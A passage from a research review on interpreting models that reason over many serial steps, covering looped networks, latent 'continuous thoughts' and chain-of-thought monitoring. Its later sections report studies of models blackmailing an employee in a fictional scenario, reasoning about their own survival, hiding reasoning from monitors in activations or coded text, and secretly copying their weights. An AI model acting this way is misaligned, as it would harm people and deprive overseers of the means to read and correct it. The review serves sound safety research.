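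Both designs eventually fail on long chains. On prompts of 30 tokens, MR-Loop applied 5.5% of relations 12 to 19 correctly. When Liang and colleagues replaced its current-entity activations with those from the first 20 tokens of the same prompt, accuracy rose to 83.6%. The relations were still usable, so the main problem was the current-entity activations. In DR-Loop, the probability assigned to the correct entity fell from 0.98 at hop 5 to 0.71 at hop 16 of a 29-hop chain.

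Neither design reliably corrects its mistakes. If *h*<sub>*k*</sub> is the chance that the first mistake occurs at step *k*, given that all earlier steps were right, the chance of getting all *K* steps right is

(1 − *h*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *h*<sub>2</sub>) ⋯ (1 − *h*<sub>*K*</sub>)

This holds even if the mistakes aren't independent. If the chance of a mistake is 1% at each of the first 11 steps and 10% at each of the next 10, the whole chain is right only 31% of the time. An explanation of each step therefore has to include how reliable that step is.

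A model can also solve long chains without following every step, so correct answers on longer chains are not enough to show that it follows the intended steps. In another task, each step multiplied the current number by a given value, added 1 and kept the remainder after division by *M*. If *M* is 50 and the multiplier is 10, numbers that differ by a multiple of 5 all lead to the same result, so a model doesn't need the exact number. If *M* is prime, different numbers lead to the same result only when the multiplier is 0. With *M* equal to 50, MR-Loop solved longer problems than it had trained on, even though the early intermediate numbers were barely readable.

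### Looking ahead without a loop

The chess program Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with an external search program, but the network also plays well alone. The network has 109 million parameters and chooses a move in one forward pass through 15 separate layers. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) found that the network represents future moves in some positions.

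In one of their puzzles, White moves a knight to the square g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. The network treats each of the 64 squares as a token. Jenner and colleagues changed the position slightly, ran the network on it, and patched the activations for one square at a time into the original run. In the middle layers, patching h4 had the largest effect, even though the rook would go there only on the third move. Across all the puzzles, patching the third move's target square at one of these layers had an average effect large enough to lower the probability of the right first move from 50% to 13%.

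One attention head often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's. In more than 10% of puzzles, setting a single number in this head's attention pattern to zero had an effect at least as large as lowering a probability from 50% to 18%. A probe identified the third move's square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights.

Jenner and colleagues selected their puzzles to make look-ahead likely. They started with 900,000 puzzles and kept the 22,500 that the network solved but a weaker version did not. They followed only one line of play in each puzzle and did not recover the network's algorithm.

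*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found evidence that the network represents the fifth and seventh moves too. The evidence is weaker for moves further ahead, and the seventh seems close to the limit. The same attention head responded to similar patterns of squares at moves 1 to 3, 3 to 5 and 5 to 7, so the network may reuse part of its method even though its layers have separate weights.

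Cruz also studied positions with two good lines of play. Patching the third move's square in one line often made the network more likely to choose the other, which suggests that it considers both. But Cruz could not determine whether this was planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

Even successful look-ahead does not always determine the move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, used a version of the logit lens to see which move the network would choose after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, the right move ranked first at an intermediate layer but not in the final output. In 63% of these puzzles, it still ranked first just before the last part of the final layer. The earlier tests for look-ahead gave similar results on the 8,648 puzzles, with somewhat smaller effects.

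The lost moves often involved sacrificing a piece, and the network usually replaced them with quieter ones. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers favour safe play. They changed the activations to give less weight to the opponent's threats, and the network then solved 71.7% of these puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change led the network to solve 519 more but lose 129 it had solved before. Someone who knew only the look-ahead mechanism would have predicted the wrong move in all 8,648 cases.

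### Comparing the four cases

The serial steps below are the layers a network applies one after another. The Sokoban figure is for a 30-move solution, a typical length in the network's training levels.

| Task | Size of network | Serial steps | What the account covers | Does it hold for more steps? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 1.29 million parameters | 9 per move, or 270 for 30 moves | The main rule for building a plan, traced to the weights; 75 of 96 channels labelled | Plans fade on larger boards, but stronger weights extend them |
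| 16-item cycle | 3.22 million parameters | 32 | Most intermediate items in most runs, but not how the layers compute a hop | Extra loops untested |
| Chains of relations | Three layers, each 256 numbers wide | 36 for 11 relations in MR-Loop | Where the current entity is and how the next relation is chosen | Yes, for several more steps, but not for very long chains |
| Chess | 109 million parameters | 15 | Some routes for information about future moves, on selected puzzles | Weaker evidence up to the seventh move |

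Of the four networks, the Sokoban network takes the most serial steps and has the most complete explanation, while the chess network takes the fewest and has the least complete one. If serial depth were the main obstacle, we would expect the opposite. But the chess network is also by far the largest, and four cases that differ in task, method and effort aren't enough to support a firm conclusion.

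Reusing weights probably made the Sokoban network easier to understand, because one description of the extension weights covers every square and every pass. In the chess network, researchers have to study each layer separately, even where two layers might do similar work.

Sesodia and colleagues provide a closer comparison, because they also trained ordinary transformers with 32 separate layers and 25.72 million parameters. At the learning rate they used for most models, none of five ordinary models solved the task, while all five runs of the main looped model did. At a lower rate, four of the five ordinary models succeeded. In one of these four, no item after the start was readable until layer 26, and then all the items on a four-hop walk became readable within five layers. In looped models trained at the same lower rate, the items became readable gradually from about the second loop.

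Both kinds of model apply 32 layers, so the number of serial steps can't explain why one was easier to read. Reusing weights may not be necessary. When Sesodia and colleagues trained the ordinary model to predict the answer at three intermediate layers as well, two of five runs solved the task, and their intermediate items appeared more gradually.

But a network can apply a rule correctly many times in a row while its activations slowly change. In MR-Loop, the average difference between unused and used relations stayed near 28 up to position 15, then fell to 16 at position 21 and 9 at position 23. Researchers who measured only at the trained lengths would have had no warning of this decline. The Sokoban network's plans also faded, but this did no harm on the small boards it trained on. To predict when such a network will fail, researchers need to know how its activations change over many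 steps as well as what each step does.

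## Looped language models and latent reasoning

Researchers studying language models trained on ordinary text have no rules like those of Sokoban or chess from which to work out which intermediate states to look for. Some of these models loop their layers or feed their own activations back as input in place of words. Researchers can easily count the layers such a model applies, but finding out how many of them perform useful computation in sequence is harder.

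### How Huginn works

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained Huginn-3.5B, a looped language model with 3.5 billion parameters, on about 800 billion tokens. It stores only eight layers, in three groups, and a forward pass works as follows:

1. Two layers, called the prelude, convert each token into a list of numbers. Together these lists form *e*.
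2. The software fills a second set of lists, the starting state *s*<sub>0</sub>, with random numbers.
3. Four layers, called the core, take in *e* and the current state and produce the next state. The model repeats this step *r* times.
4. Two layers, called the coda, convert the last state into scores for the next token.

If *R* stands for the core, each loop computes

*s*<sub>*i*</sub> = *R*(*e*, *s*<sub>*i*−1</sub>)

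A pass with *r* loops applies 2 + 4*r* + 2 layers in sequence, or 132 layers for 32 loops. The number of loops varied randomly during training, averaging 32, so the coda had to learn to read the state after many different loop counts.

The 132 layers are Huginn's available depth, the number of layers it applies one after another. Its used depth is the number it needs, in sequence, to give the same answer. Used depth can be much smaller. In one failed training run, the model learned to ignore the state from the previous loop, and it predicted text equally well with one loop or 32. It still applied 132 layers, but only the prelude, the last loop and the coda affected the output, so its used depth was eight.

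Looping improved performance in the successful run. Geiping and colleagues also trained a twin that went through the core only once. After 180 billion training tokens, the twin solved 1.8% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, and the looped model solved 9.0%. Both could write out their working. The number of useful loops varied with the prompt. On a set of science questions, accuracy stopped improving after 8 to 12 loops when the prompt contained no worked examples, after about 20 with one example, and after about 32 with 25 or more.

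### Why fixed points matter

A fixed point is a state that the core maps to itself, so that *s* = *R*(*e*, *s*). Once a model reaches one, every further loop uses as much computation as before but leaves the state unchanged.

A simple example shows how a loop can use much less serial depth than it has available. Suppose the state is a single number, and each loop halves it and adds *e*, where *e* is 3. Starting from 0, the state goes to 3, 4.5 and 5.25, and reaches 5.994 after ten loops. Starting from 100, it goes to 53, 29.5 and 17.75, and reaches 6.09 after ten loops. Both runs approach the fixed point 6, because half of 6 plus 3 is 6. The fixed point is always twice *e*, so one multiplication can replace any large number of loops. A thousand loops therefore have an available depth of a thousand but a used depth of about one.

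The loops before a state settles may still have been necessary. For example, a network that follows a chain of links and then stays on the last item has reached a fixed point, but it may have needed every earlier loop to get there. The loop at which a state settles is therefore an upper limit on the number of useful loops, and a shortcut can make the true number much smaller.

*A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether real models settle by comparing the activations after each layer with those after the same layer on loop 128. The difference soon became very small in Huginn, in a looped model called Parcae, and in a version of Meta's Llama that other researchers had converted to loop. Each layer in the core had its own fixed point, so the activations repeated the same short cycle on every loop. Ouro's activations kept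 drifting, and Ouro receives the prompt only at the start.

Geiping and colleagues had seen more complicated behaviour on some tokens in Huginn. The state for the number 3 in a problem about a "3 egg omelette" circled instead of settling, and the state for the word "wrong" in another prompt drifted steadily in one direction. They suggested that the model might use the circles to help with arithmetic and the drift to count loops, but did not test either idea. Blayney and colleagues found that the vast majority of tokens reach a fixed point.

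Blayney and colleagues also trained small looped models in which a fixed number multiplies the state that each loop passes to the next, like the one-half in the example above. They trained the models with at most 16 loops. With a factor of 0.25, the models predicted text just as well when run for more than 16 loops, but with a factor of 1, the state kept growing and the predictions got worse.

### The same work on every loop

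In an ordinary transformer, early layers often mix information between tokens, middle layers build representations that are useful for many tasks, and late layers refine the choice of the next token. Blayney and colleagues found that looped models tend to repeat a similar series of stages in each loop. Ouro's pattern of mixing resembled that of ordinary Llama models, even though it was trained with loops from the start. Huginn's pattern did not resemble that of any ordinary model they knew of.

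If each loop repeats the same stages, one description can cover every loop, which counts against the worry that shared weights might do a different job at each step. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska et al., 2026) tested that worry more directly in eight looped models. It used eight statistics to describe where each attention head attends, and compared how much a head changed between loops with how much two different heads differ. The ratio of the first to the second ranged from 0.02 to 0.44, and no model's heads swapped roles. However, the test covered only the heads in the last looped layer and none of the MLP neurons. A head can also attend to the same positions on every loop while copying different information.

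### How early the answer appears

Olszowiec and colleagues also estimated how many loops the models use. They let each model write answers, then read off its preferred token after every loop and noted when it stopped changing. In six of the eight models, between 76% and 89% of answer tokens were final after the first loop. In Huginn, 33% were final after the first loop, and it took until loops 8 to 11 of 16 for 90% to be final.

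If the models used more depth on harder problems, their choices should change more often on those problems. The number of changes per token differed by less than 0.08 between the easiest and hardest of five levels of competition maths. The one exception was Huginn on simple sums, where changes rose from 1.3 to 1.7 per token as the numbers being added grew from one digit to three.

These averages probably understate the used depth where it matters most. Many tokens in a written solution are easy to predict, and the few that introduce a new result might need far more loops. Attention also gives later tokens access to what the model computed in the final loops of earlier tokens. Olszowiec and colleagues did not test whether stopping the loops early during writing would change the answers. Geiping and colleagues ran a similar test on Huginn, stopping the loops whenever the probabilities for the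 next token had almost stopped changing. The model's score on a conversation test fell only from 5.63 to 5.56.

A model's own stopping rule is a poor guide to how much depth it uses. Ouro has a component that predicts when to stop, but it signalled to stop three to four loops after the model's preferred token had stopped changing. Extra loops can also reduce accuracy. When Olszowiec and colleagues ran the smaller base version of Ouro for six loops instead of the four it was trained with, its accuracy at predicting the next token of a prompt fell from 60.5% to 58.0%.

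### Looking for steps inside Huginn

Even if a model uses its loops, it may not use them for recognisable steps. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for these steps in Huginn with problems like (9 + 8) × 2. They told the model to give only the answer, so it could not write down an intermediate result such as 17. They translated the activations after every layer into tokens with the logit lens and with a "coda lens", which runs the activations through the two coda layers first.

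The two lenses gave very different results. For the last layer of the core, the logit lens gave words such as "friendships" and "impulse", while the coda lens gave 6, 5, 1, 7 and 2. For the first layer, the logit lens gave mostly numbers, while the coda lens gave words such as "answer" and "clarification". Part of the difference probably comes from the lenses themselves, because the coda was trained only on activations from the core's last layer and there is no reason to expect it to decode other layers well.

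Lu and colleagues then took 67 problems that Huginn had solved, in which the intermediate and final results were different single digits. In 2 × 3 + 1, for example, a model that works in steps should reach 6 before 7. They used the best-matched layer for each lens and tracked how highly each number ranked among all possible tokens. Both numbers rose quickly in rank in the first few loops, and the final result ranked above the intermediate one from the start. The order reversed in most examples at about loop six, and Lu and colleagues could not explain why.

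This is weak evidence against hidden steps. The core has four layers, so Huginn could do both operations within one loop, and a reading taken once per loop would not show their order. Lu and colleagues note that the steps may be too subtle or spread out for their tools to detect, and they did not use activation patching. Huginn also solved only 19% of the full set of problems.

Huginn's performance on GSM8K suggests that it may take few hidden reasoning steps. When it answered without writing out its working, its accuracy rose from 3.1% with 4 loops to 4.9% with 32. Accuracy then stayed at about that level up to 256 loops, although the extra loops added 896 layers of depth. When Huginn wrote out its working, it solved at least 24.9% of the problems.

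*Loop, Think, & Generalize* applies the same kind of test to a task where loops are necessary. Its models memorised invented facts and then had to combine two of them, for example to find the spouse of a song's performer. In a model that ran four layers twice, the logit lens revealed the connecting entity (the performer) first and the answer at a later layer. An ordinary eight-layer model also found the connecting entity, but failed on pairs of facts it had not had to combine before. Nothing in its training required it to store the second fact in its later layers, where that fact was needed, whereas a looped model can use the same stored facts on every loop.

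The models also used more depth on longer chains. Models trained on chains of up to 12 facts could follow chains of up to 19, but only if they ran for more loops than in training. On these chains, the output sometimes barely changed between loops for a while, as if it had reached a fixed point, even though the model was still uncertain. Stopping when the output settled therefore ended some runs too early. The models did better when they also had to be confident before stopping.

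### Feeding vectors back in

Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", adds serial steps in a different way. In an ordinary chain of thought, only the chosen token goes directly into the next forward pass. Everything else in the final activations has to be computed again or fetched by attention. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, removed the token from this process:

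1. The model reads the question and a marker that switches on latent mode.
2. It takes the final vector at the last position and uses it as the next input, in place of a token's embedding. Hao and colleagues call this vector a continuous thought.
3. It repeats the second step for a fixed number of thoughts, typically six.
4. Another marker switches latent mode off, and the model writes its answer in words.

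Each thought depends on the one before, so six thoughts require seven forward passes in a row before the first word of the answer. The model, GPT-2, has 12 layers, so seven passes raise the available depth from 12 layers to 84.

Training starts with written solutions and replaces their steps with thoughts, one step at a time. Coconut outperformed a model trained to answer immediately only when it used this schedule. It solved 34.1% of GSM8K problems with the schedule and 14.4% without it, while the immediate-answer model solved 16.5%. A model that wrote out its working solved 42.9%.

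Coconut solved 97.0% of the logic puzzles in a set called ProsQA, compared with 77.5% for written reasoning. Each puzzle gives a network of statements about invented categories and asks which category something belongs to. To see what the thoughts contained, Hao and colleagues made the model switch to words early. In one puzzle, the most probable next step after one thought was "lempus", at 0.33. After two thoughts it was "rorpus", at 0.87, which lies on a different route. They concluded that a thought can hold several routes at once and that the model performs a breadth-first search, which extends every route by one step before extending any further.

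### What remains without the thoughts

One of Hao and colleagues' experiments is a good test of whether the extra depth matters. They trained a version on the same schedule with a fixed "pause" token in place of each thought. The model can process all the pause tokens in a single pass, so it has the extra positions but only 12 layers of depth. It solved 96.6% of the ProsQA puzzles, almost as many as Coconut, but only 24.1% of the GSM8K problems. The 72 extra layers therefore seem to contribute about ten percentage points on arithmetic and nothing noticeable on the puzzles that were supposed to require search.

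Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, found that the pause version shows the same apparent search pattern as Coconut. When they kept the vector feedback but mixed up the training stages, the pattern reversed. The pattern therefore seems to come from the training schedule, so it is not evidence of a serial search through the thoughts.

They also tested trained models with the thoughts removed. The table includes a related design called CODI. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes CODI as training a model with continuous thoughts to match the activations of a teacher that reasons in text.

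| Model | Puzzles, with thoughts | Puzzles, without | Arithmetic, with thoughts | Arithmetic, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| Coconut, mixed training stages | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |
| Pause tokens | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |

Coconut clearly relies on its thoughts for arithmetic but not for the puzzles. The version with mixed training stages did better at arithmetic without thoughts, possibly because it had also learned to write the steps out in words.

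Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, separated the benefit of latent thoughts from the benefit of training. Each model they trained could answer immediately, after written working, or after latent thoughts, with the same weights and training data in all three modes. On two sets of logic puzzles, latent thoughts improved on immediate answers by at most 0.3 percentage points. On arithmetic the improvement was at most 5.9 points, and two of the four models did slightly worse with latent thoughts than when answering immediately.

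A model can therefore use its thoughts even when the task doesn't require them. If Coconut was trained to answer only after six thoughts, removing them ruins its arithmetic, but a model also trained to answer immediately may do about as well without them. Removing steps from a trained model shows how much that model depends on them. Finding out whether the task needs the depth requires a comparison with a shallower model.

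### Reading the thoughts

Since the puzzles did not require thoughts, Dilgren and Wiegreffe looked for readable steps only in arithmetic. In one problem, Carmen does three 10-minute crosswords and eight 5-minute sudokus, and the model must find the total time. The standard solution is 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. When they applied the logit lens to Coconut's thoughts, the top tokens included 30, then 40, then 70. The two multiplications do not depend on each other, so the solution has a serial depth of only two steps.

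Dilgren and Wiegreffe wrote a program to search for whole solutions of this kind among the ten highest-ranked tokens at each thought. When the program could also use numbers from the question, it found a correct solution in 93% of the problems that the GPT-2 version of Coconut solved, and in 65% to 71% of those that the other three models solved. Solutions taken from unrelated problems matched at most 8% of the time, so the search was not just finding chance matches. The program found a correct solution in 24% to 36% of the problems that the models got wrong.

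A second method does not require a solution in advance. It proposes a calculation for each thought, then tests it by changing a number in the question. If a thought appears to hold 10 × 3 = 30, changing 10 to 12 should change its top-ranked number to 36. The method confirms a solution only if every step passes this test. With three changes per step, it confirmed a solution for 67% of the problems that the GPT-2 Coconut model solved, or 93% if one successful change per step was enough. For a Coconut model based on the larger Llama-3.2-1B, the share was up to 49 percentage points lower.

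Dilgren and Wiegreffe point out that these results are correlational, because a model may represent a number without using it. Aswal and colleagues give another reason for caution. They used the logit lens and found correct intermediate results even more often in the pause version than in CODI, although the pause version does not feed its thoughts back. They also found that the thoughts followed the order of the written steps less and less closely as a solution went on.

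But patching showed that the thoughts affect the answers to arithmetic problems. Aswal and colleagues ran a model on one problem, then patched the resulting activations into a run on a different problem. In Coconut and CODI, patching all the thoughts together restored the first problem's answer more than patching the prompt did. On the puzzles, patching the thoughts had no effect. They conclude that thoughts are "hidden computation, not hidden explanation".

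### Turning activations into text

The logit lens can show only single tokens, so it would miss an intermediate state that takes a sentence to describe. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed a method at Anthropic that produces whole paragraphs. It uses two language models, both based on the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation vector *h* and writes a description of it. The reconstructor sees only the description and tries to reproduce the vector. Training rewards both for making the reconstruction *ĥ* close to the original, which means minimising the average of

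‖*h* − *ĥ*‖<sup>2</sup>

The final descriptions captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations. This formula doesn't require the descriptions to make sense to a person, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started by training the verbaliser on summaries of text, and penalised it for drifting too far from ordinary language.

In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 completed a rhyme about a carrot. The description of its activations at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had already planned its rhyme. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, reconstructed vectors from both versions, and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then changed its rhyme to match about half the time. Some descriptions contained false details, such as naming a particular king when the text had mentioned only the dynasty.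 Claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

Applying the method to latent steps looks feasible. In a looped model, every loop ends at the same layer, so one verbaliser might be able to describe all of them. Coconut's thoughts also come from a single layer. A series of descriptions, one for each loop or thought, would resemble a written chain of thought.

It would be hard to know whether such a text was right. A description can reproduce most of a vector by summarising the prompt, which hardly changes from loop to loop. If the result of the current step accounts for only 1% of the variation, a description could omit it and still score 80%. The verbaliser is also a capable language model, so if it decodes the problem (9 + 8) × 2 from the activations, it may compute 17 itself and report a step that the other model never performed.

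Researchers could check these descriptions by adapting several of the experiments above. They could start with tasks where they know every intermediate state, such as walks around a cycle. They could also change 17 to 18 in a description, reconstruct the vector from it, and see whether the model's answer changes from 34 to 36. Finally, they could generate descriptions for a matched model without the serial steps, such as the pause version of Coconut. If those descriptions included the same steps, the text would not be evidence that the extra passes had computed them.

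Another check is to replace the state with the vector reconstructed from its description and let the model continue. This check could easily mislead in Huginn. When Olszowiec and colleagues added noise fifty times as large as the starting state to Huginn and two similar models, the models refused requests and wrote broken text about as often as before. These models receive the prompt again on every loop and can recover from a damaged state, so they might give the right answer even if the description was wrong. Ouro receives the prompt only once, and noise four times as large as its starting state made it write nonsense or lose information about the question. A correct answer from Ouro after the replacement would therefore be better evidence that the description was right.

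### Are latent steps simple?

The evidence on whether latent steps are hidden but simple differs between the designs. When Coconut and CODI answer arithmetic questions correctly, their latent steps are usually readable and resemble the written solution, and many of these steps change as expected when the question changes. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) reports that using such analysis to edit latent states makes models more accurate without further training. But both models learned from written solutions, which may explain much of this readability. Dilgren and Wiegreffe expect that their methods may fail on models that learn latent reasoning without such solutions.

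Huginn learned to use its loops through ordinary text prediction, and nobody has a comparable account of what it computes. Researchers know that its state usually settles and that its layers do similar work on every loop, but these facts describe the general pattern of the computation, not its content. The circling states and the reversal at loop six remain unexplained. Huginn's intermediate states may encode something current tools cannot read, or Huginn may seldom take the intermediate steps researchers are looking for. The second explanation would fit its poor results when it does not write out its working.

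Neither Coconut nor Huginn is a strong test of whether serial depth itself makes a model hard to explain. Coconut performs little better than a model trained to answer immediately, and Huginn leaves most of its available depth unused on most tokens. An anonymous source claims that OpenAI's Astra is looped. If so, it may use more of its depth, but outside researchers cannot examine its activations.

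The models in *Loop, Think, & Generalize* come closer to a fair test, because they depend on their loops and were not trained on written solutions. In the two-fact case, their intermediate states are readable. But each step looks up a fact the researchers invented, so the researchers knew exactly which entity to look for.

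## Chains of thought and external search as written records

When a model writes its reasoning as text, researchers can read intermediate results without a probe. A model with 60 layers that writes 100,000 tokens can apply six million layers one after another, but it produces a readable token after every 60 layers. How much this helps depends on what the tokens contain and whether anyone can follow so many of them.

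### Why long reasoning passes through text

Because a result from a high layer can get back to a low layer only as a written token, Korbak and colleagues argue that a standard transformer cannot reason for long without putting some of its reasoning into words. The argument has three parts:

1. A chain of steps that is too long for one forward pass must go through the text at some point.
2. Some tasks require such a chain.
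3. By default, people can understand the text, because models learn from human writing and tend to use words as people do.

Korbak and colleagues think the most severe risks, such as a model secretly copying its own weights to another computer, probably involve tasks of this kind, but they call this an open question.

The architecture guarantees only that a small amount of information passes through the text. Suppose a task takes 600 layer applications in a row. A 60-layer model needs ten passes, so it has to write at least nine tokens to connect them. With a vocabulary of 100,000, nine tokens can hold about 150 bits, which is enough for a few intermediate results but not for an account of 600 layers of work. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the text might look harmless while the incriminating reasoning stays in the activations.

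### Does the task need the written steps?

A model has to write out its reasoning on a task only if it has no shorter way to the answer. If it knows that the eight-item cycle repeats, it can divide by eight instead of writing out a thousand lookups. Models can also do more without writing than they used to. Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, found that the length of the tasks models can complete this way had doubled roughly every year. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the length for OpenAI's Astra at probably 15 to 40 minutes of human work.

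Looping makes each pass longer, so more steps can happen before any text appears. Fortune (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had limited looping in Astra. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* points out that further loops on the same token presumably stop helping eventually. If so, a long enough chain of reasoning still has to pass through the text, though after more steps than in an ordinary transformer.

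Models seem to hide less when they need to write out their reasoning to complete a task. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) cites earlier work in which hard enough tasks forced models to reveal their reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) suggests that the risk of Astra evading monitors may be largely confined to tasks that need less reasoning.

### Does the text carry the steps?

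A model may also write long passages that contribute nothing to its answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for such passages by comparing three ways of predicting a model's final answer from an unfinished chain of thought. They trained probes to predict the answer from the model's activations, interrupted the model and made it answer at once, and asked another language model whether the text so far had reached an answer.

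On questions that mostly required recall, the probes and the interrupted model were accurate almost from the start, long before the text revealed the answer. On graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy rose at nearly the same rate under all three methods, so the text seemed to keep pace with the computation. The difference between the two kinds of question was smaller in OpenAI's GPT-OSS. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (Xu, 2026) similarly found that on tasks with several dependent parts, a clear signal of the final answer appears only at the end of the chain.

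Even a useful chain of thought can continue long after the model has become confident in its answer. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) studied only chains that had substantially raised the model's confidence in its answer. They interrupted the model after every sentence and found that its confidence usually jumped at a single sentence and then stayed high. Google's Gemma 4 often reached this point after 13% to 23% of its tokens, and a smaller GPT-OSS model after 43% to 68%.

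They then changed some of the numbers in the GPT-OSS model's text by 1 to 5 and made it answer a set of hard maths problems. The table shows how often the answer stayed the same:

| Share of numbers changed | Changes before the jump, with later text removed | Changes after the jump, with earlier text intact |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The comparison exaggerates the difference, because removing the later text also removed any chance to correct the altered numbers. The later text did have some effect, since changing half its numbers changed 28% of the answers. A step that checks a correct result does not change the answer either, but it might have caught a mistake in another run.

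### A readable state is not an explanation

*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) compares a language model to a person who has to solve a problem on a whiteboard but loses all memory of the work every ten seconds, and can add only one word before each reset. The board has to hold whatever the person needs to continue. It does not have to show the calculations behind each word, and the person could write in a private code.

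The text is the model's only lasting state. The software stores activations from earlier tokens to save time, but the model could recompute all of them from the text. Levy and colleagues therefore treat the tokens as a state that lets the computation continue, rather than an explanation of how it works.

Their main example is a program that writes the Catalan numbers, which begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. To get each new number, the program multiplies pairs of earlier ones and adds the products:

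1 × 14 + 1 × 5 + 2 × 2 + 5 × 1 + 14 × 1 = 42

The program uses all the earlier numbers to compute 42, but its output shows none of these multiplications, so the text contains the trace but not the step rule. A reader who saw only 1, 2, 5, 14 might guess that each number is three times the previous one, minus 1, which fits all four numbers but gives 41 next.

The trace may also be incomplete. Another program could compute two numbers at a time and write only the second, giving 1, 5, 42. A third could add 10 to each number before writing it and subtract 10 when reading it back, giving 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52. Levy and colleagues use the last example to show that a model need not use words the way a reader understands them. They also cite experiments in which models trained to write irrelevant reasoning still gave accurate answers.

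These examples show what models can do, but don't establish how often they do it. OpenAI reports no evidence that Astra hides coded reasoning in ordinary-looking text. A written state can also be useful even if it doesn't explain how the model produced it. For example, someone who reads a plan to delete a file can stop the model without knowing how its layers produced the plan. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) lists ways monitoring can fail: the text may omit the relevant information or make it hard to understand, or the monitor may make the wrong prediction even when the information is clear. It also finds that developers can train models to write text that is easier to monitor.

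People seem to misjudge how a model uses its text. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025), 80 people read a model's reasoning on simple maths problems and chose which of four earlier sentences had influenced a later one. The researchers had determined the right answer by deleting each earlier sentence in turn and having the model regenerate the later one. Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

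The test is harsh, though. In one question, the influential sentence was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without it, the model would have started its next sentence with "So first" instead of restating a distance from the problem. This change may not have affected its answer. The models could also solve every problem in the test easily, so they may not have needed the text.

### Which sentences does the answer depend on?

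In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) measured a sentence's effect on the final answer by resampling. They cut a chain of thought just before the sentence, let the model continue 100 times, and kept the continuations whose first sentence differed in meaning from the original. They then compared the answers these reached with those from 100 continuations that included the original sentence.

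This can give a very different result from interrupting the model. One of their problems asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first works toward 20, because the number has five digits and each takes up to four binary digits. But the leading 6 takes only three (110), so the right answer is 19. Suppose the model now writes that it will check by converting the number to decimal. If someone interrupts it there, it will probably still answer 20, so the sentence seems to have no effect. If it continues, the conversion may lead it to 19.

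Across 20 chains on ten difficult maths problems, sentences that did calculations scored highest under interruption, while those that planned or expressed doubt about earlier work scored higher under resampling. Bogdan and colleagues also measured dependence inside the network by blocking attention to one sentence and recording how later ones changed. This measure's correlation with resampling averaged only 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences close together. Part of the difference is expected, because blocking attention measures direct effects while resampling also includes indirect ones.

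Deleting a sentence from a chain of thought can be misleading because the model may write the same idea again. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that models could often recover the right answer from the remaining steps even after losing an important one. To keep a deleted idea from returning, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, resampled until it stayed out of the rest of the chain. In a fictional scenario where models sometimes blackmail an employee, sentences about the model's own survival were easy to remove and had almost no effect on whether it chose blackmail. Sentences containing plans for the blackmail were harder to remove and had a larger effect.

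Macar and colleagues also found that inserting handwritten sentences had little effect on the models' decisions, while inserting sentences the models might have written themselves sometimes prevented blackmail entirely. Earlier experiments that used handwritten edits may therefore have underestimated how much models rely on their chains of thought.

Resampling can also reveal the effect of something the text never mentions. In another experiment, a prompt said that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. Macar and colleagues took chains that followed this hint without mentioning it, and copied longer and longer parts of them into a prompt without the hint. The model became more likely to give the professor's answer as it received more of the chain, usually without a jump at any one sentence. The hint had influenced many small choices, so no single sentence would have shown a reader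 what had gone wrong. For instance, the word "Wait", which often introduces a correction, appeared 30% less often in hinted chains.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tested whether a reader could find the influential steps at all. They defined the importance of a step as

P(final answer | text including the step) − P(final answer | text before the step)

and estimated both probabilities from 50 continuations. In one chain, two steps began with almost the same words, each suggesting a possible error. One had no effect. The other uncovered a sign error and raised the probability of the final answer from about 52% to 94%.

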